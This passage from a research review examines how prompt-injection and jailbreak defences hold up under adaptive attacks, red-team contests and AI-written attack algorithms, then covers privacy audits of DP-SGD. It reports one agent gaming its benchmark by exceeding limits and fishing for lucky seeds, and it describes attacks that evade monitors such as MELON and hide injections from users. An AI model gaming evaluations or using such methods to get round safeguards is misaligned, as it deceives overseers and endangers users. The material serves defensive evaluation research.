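| Added instructions | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

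Nasr and colleagues warn that these numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each original paper's own test where they could, so the tasks, the attacks and the definition of success differ. Some defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections. The table is good evidence that the original tests were too weak, but the hospital shouldn't use it to choose a product.

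PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate work. An agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39 percent with PIGuard. Making the filter less strict to fix this might let more attacks through.

The experiments on MELON measured how much knowing the defence's design helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. An automated search without any information about this design still succeeded 76 percent of the time on one model, because some of its texts happened to work only in the real run. With access to the paper and the implementation, the search soon began to target such texts, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

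The defences that train on attacks failed in a way researchers had already seen with images. A model that learns to resist a fixed collection of attacks doesn't learn to resist new ones. For images, training has produced real robustness only when it computes new attacks against the current model at every step, and only against the kind of attack it computes.

### The same defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

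The hospital could add spotlighting and prompt sandwiching to its assistant in an afternoon. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Sandwiching repeats the doctor's request after the referral letter, so that the model still acts on it. Nasr and colleagues tested both defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel bookings and workplace chat. They used a single template from the benchmark as the fixed attack and their search as the adaptive attack.

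| Model | No defence: fixed / adaptive | Spotlighting: fixed / adaptive | Sandwiching: fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

When spotlighting was used with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, 1 percent of fixed attacks and 99 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded. A developer who ran only the fixed test would have seen spotlighting reduce the success rate from 5 to 1 percent, and might have concluded that it blocks four out of five attacks that would otherwise succeed.

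The fixed test is even less useful for GPT-5 Mini, because its template never worked on that model, even without a defence, and so could not have shown an improvement. The search's success rate did fall, from 75 to 47 percent, when spotlighting was added. The researchers conclude that defensive prompts like spotlighting add no robustness. That is clearly right for the other three models but less certain for GPT-5 Mini, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs.

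Neither defence made successful attacks on Gemini noticeably harder to find. The median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence and 14 with either one. These medians exclude failed searches, but few searches on Gemini failed.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because most of the attacks they chose can't change a plan that the agent fixes before it reads untrusted text. They suggest testing these designs on tasks where the plan has to depend on that text.

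### What human attackers add

A short program finds harmful changes to an image classifier's input far better than any person could. People have had the advantage against language models, because they can invent a pretext that no search has tried. Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent.

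That comparison is between hundreds of people and one run of an automated search. Only three contestants individually attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. So a large group did much better than the search, but a single skilled person did at most slightly better. If the hospital hires one expert for a week, it may learn less than it would from an automated search and a small contest together.

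Average success rates understated how thoroughly the contestants beat the defences. MELON cut the share of successful submissions on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 to 0.4 percent in one challenge, but contestants still produced 69 successful injections against it overall. In another challenge, the success rate on a smaller Gemini model was 44 percent with spotlighting and 29 percent without it. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers, because contestants differed greatly in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so the two groups of submissions weren't equivalent.

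The security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest with several AI developers and the British and US government institutes for AI security. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final message also hid what had happened. In the hospital example, the assistant would send out the patient list and then give the doctor a normal summary of the letter.

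For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the contest ended. The success rate would have fallen if the contestants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the same models might have appeared considerably safer in a contest with the same rules but without those people.

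Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks in a single exchange, because contestants had advantages most real attackers lack, such as seeing the whole conversation and knowing exactly which action to trigger. This reasoning is fair for typical attackers, but it doesn't prove an upper bound, because a more skilled contestant could have found attacks that nobody in the contest did.

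### Attackers with more time

The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three language models attack three others in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see how the defender had responded in earlier rounds, but the defender started afresh each round. The attackers succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of contests in the first round, and in 7.9 to 16.8 percent within 15 rounds.

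Much of this increase could come from repetition alone, since a 1 percent chance per round adds up to about 14 percent over 15 independent rounds. Even so, a single-round test would have made these systems look almost perfectly safe.

Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though they also used three times as many attempts. A defence that added one paragraph about where content comes from cut the number of successful attacks in six scenarios from 110 to 70 out of 270.

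### AI agents that write the attacks

Adapting an attack to a defence used to require an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an AI agent can do this. The agent receives the code of a published image defence and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a set limit so that the defended model misclassifies them. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 from a course for people learning to attack such defences.

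In the final version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87 percent of the course exercises but only 37 percent of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Sonnet broke 13 percent of the real defences and Opus broke 30 percent, so a tester who compared them only on the exercises would have missed most of the difference.

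The agents often failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. In an earlier version of the paper, the best agent got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, and completed a full attack on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. An attack program may likewise fail on the hospital's model for a trivial reason, so the tester should first check that it works on an undefended copy.

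These results come from models released up to the first half of 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents the harder job of writing new general-purpose attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 published ones. For about 100 rounds, each agent read the existing results, wrote a variant and tested it. The algorithms then had to work on examples the agents hadn't seen.

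One target was an open filter model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction, the best published algorithm got 48 percent past the filter, while two runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that got 75 and 80 percent past it. Other algorithms that the agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded on all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The best published algorithm succeeded on 82 percent, even after automatic tuning. The goal in that test was only to make the model print a particular word, which may be easier than getting an agent to email a patient list.

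The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library. Some also cheated. After running out of real improvements, one agent lengthened its attack texts beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random numbers, which improved its score in development but not on the new examples. *Claudini* compares the agents with published algorithms, not people, so it doesn't show whether they can replace skilled human attackers.

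The algorithms also require the model's weights, so the hospital is more exposed to them if it builds its assistant on a model that anyone can download than if it uses one that outsiders can only query. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that attacks through the text of requests and rewrites its own attack program. Its attacks worked across five model families. In a comparison on GPT-4.1, the agent did worst when it could only adjust settings, better when it could choose from a library of strategies, and best when it could change the whole program.

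*Claudini* argues that every new defence should survive this kind of automated research before anyone believes the claims made for it. This seems a reasonable minimum, since a developer can now run such a test without hiring specialists. Passing would still show only that one agent with one budget found no successful attack.

Some recent papers take adaptive testing more seriously but are limited by the available attacks. *APEX* (October 2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, reports a success rate of 0 percent under adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. On a third, AgentDojo, the researchers tried an automated attack that did barely better than the benchmark's fixed attacks. They left this result out of their stress tests because the attack was too weak to test the defence properly, and they say a broader evaluation would need more effective strategies. This is more honest than reporting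 another zero, but readers still can't tell whether the defence is strong on AgentDojo.

### Bounties and tests of deployed safeguards

Developers of the largest models pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a bounty programme for Anthropic's filters, which check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to all ten of the programme's forbidden requests. According to the paper, no participant found one in an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks.

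The true number of hours could plausibly be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers estimated it from usage logs and checked it against the hours that participants reported. This method may overstate the total. Even if every attempt in 4,720 hours failed, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that attackers of similar skill need more than about 1,600 hours per success on average, which is a week's work for forty people.

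The result also depends on how the programme defined success. In the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants had to find a technique that worked for all eight target requests. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Someone who got full instructions for only seven requests would therefore not have found a universal jailbreak. This definition may suit a developer worried about an attacker who needs help with every step of making a weapon, but it would be a poor one for the hospital, because a single successful request could expose the patient list.

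Such definitions are now publicly disputed. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. Anthropic described the jailbreak that prompted the US government's response as potentially "narrow" and non-universal. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common rating system modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. This would at least let a developer report a serious but narrow jailbreak without calling the model simply "broken" or "not broken".

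Attacks on the leading models seem to have become harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls in Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that in September 2024 contestants often broke Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Setting up an attack on an agent now requires much more technical expertise, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

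Fredrikson sells such tests, but his account is plausible. It also makes the results of future contests harder to interpret. If a contest finds fewer breaks than the previous one, the models may have improved, or the people who could have broken them may not have taken part. Gray Swan's new contest offers $300,000 in prizes and training for beginners, partly to keep enough attackers involved.

Automated scoreboards avoid this problem by running the same tests on every model. In the November 2026 results of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan draws its attacks from its contests and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. These rates are useful for comparing models, but attackers may be able to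 try more than once.

### Making attacks expensive

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, measures the security of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000.

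The $300 is a firm upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, because someone has broken the models for less. The testers got as far as $14,000 without success, but that doesn't establish a minimum, since a more skilled attacker might need only $1,000.

Making an attack more expensive is still worthwhile, even without a proof. A thief who wants one patient's file is unlikely to spend $14,000 on it. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but they still recommend filters as a limited part of a broader defence, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. An attack that takes thousands of attempts also gives the hospital time to notice and block the account.

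The argument is weaker when attackers can reuse their work. An attacker who spends $14,000 on an injection that works at 700 hospitals pays $20 per hospital. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that a freely available jailbreak published for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested.

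Costs also fall as AI systems take over the work. The agents in the early version of *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Most of them failed, but an attacker can afford many failures at that price. Cryptographers can compensate for faster computers by using longer keys, which add very little work for the defender and a great deal for the attacker. Nobody has an equivalent for language models. Nasr and colleagues therefore object to treating a defence as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

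The other argument for attack tests is that they find failures no theorem describes. The DeepSeek result is one example, since no proof would have revealed that the company had forgotten to fix a known weakness. Gray Swan's contest is another. It required the agent to hide the attack from the user, and a judge can recognise a misleading summary without a mathematical definition of one.

The hospital can learn much more from these tests if it tells the attackers how its defence works. Nasr and colleagues recommend this to AI companies, and advise researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand, since the designer often knows best where the weak points are. Hiding the design would make the test result look better, but former employees, suppliers and persistent users could all learn how the assistant works, so the defence should follow Kerckhoffs's rule for ciphers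 and hold even when attackers know its design.

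## Privacy audits: attacking a procedure that has a proof

Attack tests are also useful when a training procedure already has a proof. In a privacy audit, a tester attacks the procedure and turns the result into a statistical lower bound on its ε. If the bound is above the ε the developer claims, the proof or the software has an error, but most bounds are well below the claimed ε.

The guarantee has to hold for every possible record, so the tester can invent an unusual one instead of waiting for an unusual patient. This invented record, called a canary, is designed to leave a visible trace in the model. An example is a blank scan labelled "relapse". The tester adds the canary to the training data, then tries to tell from the trained model whether it was there.

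### From guesses to a lower bound

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set out the basic method for DP-SGD. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. The tester prepares two training sets that are identical except for the canary.
2. They train many models on each set, with fresh random noise every time.
3. They give each model a score, such as how small its error on the canary is, and guess that the canary was present if the score exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.
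4. They count the correct detections and the false alarms, and put confidence limits on the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR).
5. They convert these limits into a lower bound on ε.

The last step uses the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which every attack on a differentially private procedure must obey. Solving it for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Suppose the hospital trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The tester detects the canary in 500 of the first group and raises no false alarms in the second. Using these raw rates in the formula would divide by zero and give an infinite ε, even though the next model might have produced a false alarm. The tester therefore uses the highest FPR and lowest TPR that are still plausible. With 95 percent confidence in each case, the true FPR is below 0.3 percent and the true TPR is above 47.3 percent. If δ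 is negligible, ε is at least ln(0.473/0.003), or about 5. This bound holds with at least 90 percent confidence, because it depends on both limits. For 95 percent confidence overall, the bound falls to 4.8.

If the tester had detected the canary in all 1,000 models, the bound would have risen only to about 5.8. That is the most that 1,000 runs each way can certify, even if the training procedure provides no privacy. To certify an ε of 8, the tester would need about 9,000 runs each way without a mistake, and each further unit of ε multiplies the number of runs by 2.7. If an audit reports 5.8 for a model with a proven ε of 20, that result may depend more on the tester's computing budget than on the model.

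### Canaries that survive clipping

The choice of canaries limited the first audits more than the number of runs did. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient, so a record that would normally distort the model has little effect. Jagielski and colleagues tried a standard attack that plants images with a small added pattern. On a set of clothing photographs, the attack never certified an ε above 0.11, even when they clipped the gradients without adding noise, a setting with no privacy guarantee.

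They designed a better canary by finding the direction in which the training data varies least, because a small change in that direction stands out. They could also plant several copies of the canary and divide the resulting bound by the number of copies, because the proven limit for k records is k times the limit for one. Their lower bounds were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods and within about a factor of ten of the proven limit.

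The factor-of-ten gap was wide but informative at the time. Better proofs had already lowered the proven ε of DP-SGD more than 1,000-fold compared with the simplest analysis, and the audits showed that further proofs could not lower it that much again. Jagielski and colleagues did not think attacks could ever measure privacy definitively, since nobody can anticipate all future attacks. They compared the role of audits to that of code-breaking in cryptography.

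A year later, Nasr, Song and colleagues reached the proven limit in an audit that let the tester choose the whole training set. A training set chosen for an audit can make the model useless, so their result shows that the proof is tight in the worst case, but it doesn't show how much a model trained on real scans leaks.

### Using the shape of the noise

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) gets much more information from each run. In one version, the tester inserts a canary at individual training steps and checks whether its gradient is visible in the noisy update. A single run has thousands of steps, so it provides thousands of observations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces the required training runs to two.

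The tester also uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian. If the procedure's true trade-off curve is Gaussian, one measured pair of error rates is enough to determine a lower bound on μ, and so on the whole curve:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − highest plausible FPR) − Φ⁻¹(highest plausible share of missed canaries)

In the example with 500 detections and no false alarms, the two rates are 0.3 and 52.7 percent, so μ is at least about 2.7. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this corresponds to an ε of about 14. If the hospital's software had reported ε = 8, the direct calculation's bound of 5 would have been consistent with that report, but the Gaussian calculation would have revealed an error using the same 2,000 models.

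The choice of formula also affects audits of correct software. The hospital's run from the worked case has μ = 1, or ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose a tester has the best possible attack on it and again trains 1,000 models each way. With the direct formula, the tester can typically certify an ε of only about 1.5, even with a well-chosen threshold. With the Gaussian formula, the tester can certify about 3.7. Neither the proof nor the attack could be improved, so most of the apparent gap between them would come from the statistics.

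The Gaussian formula is valid for that run as long as the tester sees every step, because the curve is then exactly Gaussian. It isn't always valid elsewhere, as Modi and colleagues show with two small counterexamples. In one, the procedure draws random batches, so the canary sometimes has no effect, and the result is a mixture of two bell curves instead of one shifted curve. In the other, the tester sees only the final output. Many published audits use the formula in such cases, where it is an approximation rather than a proof.

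### Auditing with a single run

Training thousands of models is impractical when the models are large. Even with small image classifiers and only 400 models per audit, Modi and colleagues needed 5 to 20 data-centre graphics processors for 5 to 30 hours each time.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces the many runs with many canaries in a single run. The tester creates, say, 1,000 canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and trains one model. The tester then guesses the results of the tosses, and can guess "included" for the highest-scoring canaries, "excluded" for the lowest-scoring ones, and make no guess about the rest.

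All the canaries affect the same model, so the guesses are not independent. Treating the canaries as one large group would be valid but almost useless, because the tester would have to divide the bound by the size of the group. Steinke and colleagues prove that this division is unnecessary if an independent coin toss decides whether each canary is included. Apart from a small correction for δ, the tester is no more likely to get a high number of guesses right than if each guess were independently correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

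If the tester makes 100 guesses and 95 are right, this probability is at least 89.8 percent with 95 percent confidence, so ε is at least 2.2. If all 100 are right, ε is at least 3.5. The number of guesses limits the result, as the number of runs does in the older method.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the method certified that ε was at least 1.8, while the proven upper limit was 4. The tester could see every training step, and the canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5 percent. The hospital could use this method on the model it plans to publish, but it would have to accept a model trained partly on fake patients.

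The bound is loose because it must hold for any private procedure, including one that gives every guess the highest chance of being right that ε allows. DP-SGD rarely reveals that much. In the hospital's run, even the best possible attacker is right only 69.1 percent of the time, and a tester who did that well on about 5,000 canaries would certify a lower bound on ε of less than 0.8. Guessing only about the canaries with the most extreme scores raises the bound but still leaves it below the proven ε.

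*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the scores directly instead of converting them into guesses. At each training step, the tester measures how far the noisy update points in the direction of a canary's gradient, then adds up these measurements over the run. The total is almost pure noise if the canary was excluded, while an included canary adds a small increase each time it enters a batch. By the central limit theorem, the total closely follows a bell curve in both cases.

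In a configuration with 2,500 steps, each canary entered about 8 percent of the batches, and the noise multiplier was 2.62. The pushes add up to about 205, and the total noise has a standard deviation of about 131, so the centres of the two bell curves are 1.56 standard deviations apart. The tester estimates the centre and width of each curve from the canaries, allows for errors in these estimates, and reports the smallest ε that is still plausible.

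For a model with a proven ε of 8, this audit certified a lower bound of about 6.7. On the same task, the method of Steinke and colleagues certified 3.3. A later method by Mahloujifar and colleagues, which uses the trade-off curve but still relies on guesses, certified 4.7. The new audit got tighter bounds with 100 canaries than the older methods did with nearly 2,500.

This is a large improvement, but the tester must see every step and insert artificial gradients. The confidence level is also valid only if the scores follow bell curves. Agrawal and colleagues checked this assumption for their own runs, and their audit caught three errors they had planted in the software. An error that changed the shape of the scores' distribution, and not just its centre or width, could make the reported bound unreliable.

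### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

Many published audits also contain a statistical mistake. The tester tries many thresholds on the same scores and reports the highest lower bound. Each threshold has a 5 percent chance of giving a bound that is too high, but the highest of many bounds has a greater chance of being too high, because picking it favors errors in that direction.

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on simulated procedures whose true μ was known. At a claimed error rate of 5 percent, up to 19.4 percent of the audits reported more leakage than there was. Collecting more data made this worse. The mistake had gone unnoticed because most audits are so loose that even an inflated lower bound stays below the proven limit.

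The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the scores and calculate the bound on the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend a variant that wastes less data. The tester divides the scores into five parts and uses each part in turn to choose a threshold and the other four to calculate a bound. The tester then reports the highest of the five bounds. Because the highest is chosen, each bound must have an error rate of only 1 percent.

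They then repeated several well-known audits and calculated the bounds both ways. For the one-run audit of Steinke and colleagues, the valid bound was 34 percent lower at a proven ε of 1 (0.36 instead of 0.55) and 13 percent lower at a proven ε of 8 (about 3.1 instead of 3.6). The bounds for the version by Mahloujifar and colleagues fell by similar amounts. The largest change was in the white-box audit from *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, where the bound at ε = 1 fell by 93 percent, from 0.54 to 0.04. Jagielski and colleagues had chosen their threshold correctly, and the five-part method raised their bounds by up to 40 percent.

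Bias in the old method explains only part of the reduction. The valid methods are also overcautious. In the simulations, they overstated the leakage in fewer than 0.5 percent of audits, when 5 percent would have been acceptable. The best achievable bounds probably lie between the old and new ones. Dorseuil and colleagues still regard the old figures as informative estimates of leakage, but not as certified lower bounds. The difference matters most when a regulator uses an audit to check a developer's privacy promise. With the faulty method, the regulator could accuse up to one in five honest developers of breaking their promise, instead of at most one in twenty.

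### What the tester can see and change

Audits differ in what the tester can see and what they can insert into training. The most powerful tester can replace the canary's gradient with any list of numbers. A weaker tester can only add a record and must use the gradient the model computes from it.

Cebere and colleagues let the tester insert gradients but see only the model's starting and final weights. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) let the tester add only a record, but also choose the starting weights. Choosing the weights is fair because the proof of DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, including those that make one record easiest to detect.

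Dorseuil and colleagues repeated four audits. The table gives the average lower bounds they obtained with the original calculation and with the best valid one.

| Audit | Tester inserts | Tester sees | Proven ε | Original calculation | Valid calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* | gradients | every step | 8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Cebere and colleagues | gradients | starting and final weights | 8 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
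| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | a record and the starting weights | final model | 10 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | a record | final model | 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The models and datasets differ, so the order of the first three rows means little, but the drop to the last row is too large to ignore. A tester who can choose either the gradients or the starting weights reaches most of the proven limit, while one who can only add a record to an ordinary training run reaches about an eighth of it.

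The third row comes from an easy case, where the developer retrains only a network's last layer. Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained whole networks with a proven ε of 10. With 1,000 training records, they measured an ε of 7.21 for handwritten digits and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. With the full datasets, the figures were 6.48 and 4.96. They chose the thresholds in the way Dorseuil and colleagues criticise, so the valid bounds would be somewhat lower.

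The last two audits measure only the final model's output for the canary, so someone who can query the model and see its confidence values could run the same attack without the weights. However, outsiders cannot normally choose the starting weights. If the hospital draws them at random on its own computer, the last row is probably the better guide to what an outsider could learn. The third row becomes relevant if the hospital starts from a pretrained model that a stranger put online, because the stranger chose those weights.

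In their survey, Annamalai and colleagues judge audits by whether they need only one or two runs, leave the software unmodified, and come close to the proven limit. They found audits that meet all three criteria only for simple procedures, such as adding noise to a single number, and none for DP-SGD. A newer audit by Agrawal and colleagues comes closer, but it modifies the training by inserting gradients. The hospital therefore has no test of its finished software that needs only one or two runs and reliably detects leakage moderately above the proven limit.

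### Two procedures with the same proof

Modi and colleagues begin their August 2026 paper by observing that audits of DP-SGD have come within about 30 percent of the proven limit under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. That matches the published figures, but with valid statistics, the white-box audit in the first row of the table supports only 46 to 75 percent of the proven value at ε = 4 and above. Still, the published audits suggested that better proofs would not show DP-SGD to be much more private than already proven, so Modi and colleagues looked for a different procedure that would leak less under audit.

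The variant removes conspicuous records during training. After each pass over the data, the program scores every record, for example by the largest number in its gradient, and drops the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8 to 10 percent of the records in the two image datasets tested.

Filtering out the records with the highest scores doesn't change the proven ε. Suppose one dataset contains four patients with scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, and a second contains the same patients plus Anna, whose score is 8. If the program drops the two highest scores from each dataset, the first keeps the patients with 4 and 2, and the second keeps those with 7, 4 and 2. The datasets still differ by one record, so the usual proof applies to the next step. This works because each score depends only on the record itself and on a model that the program has already trained privately.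 A filter that compared each record with the average of all the others would need a different proof.

With a proven ε of 10 and a blank image as the canary, an audit using 1,000 models trained on handwritten digits gave a lower bound on ε of 4.01 for ordinary DP-SGD and 0.09 for the filtered variant. Filtering reduced accuracy from 98.6 to 97.9 percent. With the special canary of Jagielski and colleagues, filtering lowered the bound from 3.46 to zero. But with a mislabelled digit as the canary, the bound was still 0.69 after filtering. On a dataset of shopping records, the filter did less to reduce leakage and lowered accuracy by more than four points at ε = 10.

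These figures rely on the Gaussian formula and on thresholds chosen afterwards, as Modi and colleagues acknowledge. When they used separate models to choose the threshold and avoided the Gaussian formula, the figure for ordinary DP-SGD fell from 4.01 to between 0.13 and 1.16, depending on how they split the models. The filtered variant stayed at zero, so the difference remains, but they can certify much less leakage for ordinary DP-SGD than 4.01.

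The result may be because the filtered variant actually leaks less. In one test, the program dropped the canary after about six of the 100 passes, so the model had little time to memorise it. The researchers also tried to design a canary that the filter would miss, but the program still dropped it by about the 17th pass on average, and its audit result was zero. Removing the most exposed records can make others more vulnerable, so they also audited every other training image. None leaked nearly as much as the canary did in ordinary DP-SGD.

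The other explanation is that the audits can't detect what still leaks. A canary works because it is conspicuous, and the filter removes conspicuous records, so the standard audits test the variant with the records it handles best. In a test where the tester could control gradients, the researchers planted 500 identical canaries with scores just below the filter's threshold. The measured leakage was 27.26 with or without the filter. This figure applies to the whole group of 500, so it does not contradict the proven limit of 10 for one record.

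They also found an attack that works better because of the filter. The tester plants 500 gradients of size 1 in one direction and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancel. If the filter removes only the first group, the second becomes visible. The measured leakage for the group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. The researchers could not reproduce this attack with actual training records because they could not control gradient sizes closely enough.

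Each explanation can be true for a different attacker. The filter probably makes little difference against the attacker in the proof, who controls the data and sees every step, because a record that always ranks just below the threshold gets the same treatment as in ordinary DP-SGD. The filter may well help against someone who has only the final model and is looking for an unusual patient. Modi and colleagues say that either the true leakage is smaller or researchers need new tests. They propose that developers use audit results as a target when designing training procedures, and they expect that target to change as audits improve.

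That proposal has the same risk as any defence designed against known attacks. Auditors have been attacking ordinary DP-SGD for six years, but so far only the people who invented this filter have tried to get round it. If the hospital used the filter, it should still state the proven ε of 10 as its guarantee and report the near-zero audit result separately, with a description of the canaries.

The filter also removes rare examples at a higher rate than common ones, which matters in medicine. Modi and colleagues tested it on images of coloured digits in which a minority of each class had an unusual colour. When the minority made up 0.5 percent of a class, the filter removed all the minority images but only about 1 percent of the majority. When the minority made up a quarter of a class, the filter removed 3 to 4 percent of the minority and still about 1 percent of the majority. At the hospital,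 the filter could first remove the records of patients with rare tumours, whose scans the model most needs to learn from.

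## Proven and unproven defences under the same attacks

Developers who train with differential privacy often settle for an ε of 8 or more, because smaller values reduce accuracy too much. Even then, training is slower, the model is less accurate, and the proven guarantee is weak. These developers might do better with an unproven defence that slows training less and preserves more accuracy.

### The case against a large ε

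In *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), including Domingo-Ferrer, whose doubts about privacy attacks came up earlier, argue that most private machine learning is private mainly in name. They compare ε = 8 to a survey in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully 99.97 percent of the time, which protects hardly anyone. Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, recommended an ε of about 1 or less. With a much larger ε, the critics say, DP-SGD is just a way of adding noise, and developers have to attack the model to find out how much privacy it provides. Few do, because they assume that anything called differentially private is private enough.

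The critics ran such tests themselves. They compared DP-SGD with two ordinary measures against overfitting: dropout, which randomly disables connections in the network during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

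| Training | Test accuracy | Attacker's advantage | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.4% | 0.64 | 88 s |
| Dropout and L2 regularisation | 71.8% | 0.10 | 97 s |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 44.0% | 0.09 | 3,819 s |
| DP-SGD, ε = 483 | 49.9% | 0.10 | 4,255 s |

The ordinary measures protected the data about as well as DP-SGD, improved accuracy and hardly slowed training. On handwritten digits, dropout alone matched the protection of DP-SGD at ε = 8, with an attacker's advantage of 0.19, and reached 98 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent for DP-SGD.

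They also had trouble reaching a chosen ε. The noise needed depends on the number of training steps, but adding noise may change how many steps the model needs. They had to train one model six times to get close to ε = 0.1, and strictly speaking, a proof would have to cover all six runs. A developer can avoid this by fixing the number of steps in advance, but training may then stop too early.

This is a serious case, but parts of it are weaker than they look. The survey comparison assumes that DP-SGD leaks as much as ε = 8 alone would allow, but the full trade-off curve sets a much stricter limit. The guarantee is still weak, but it is far better than none.

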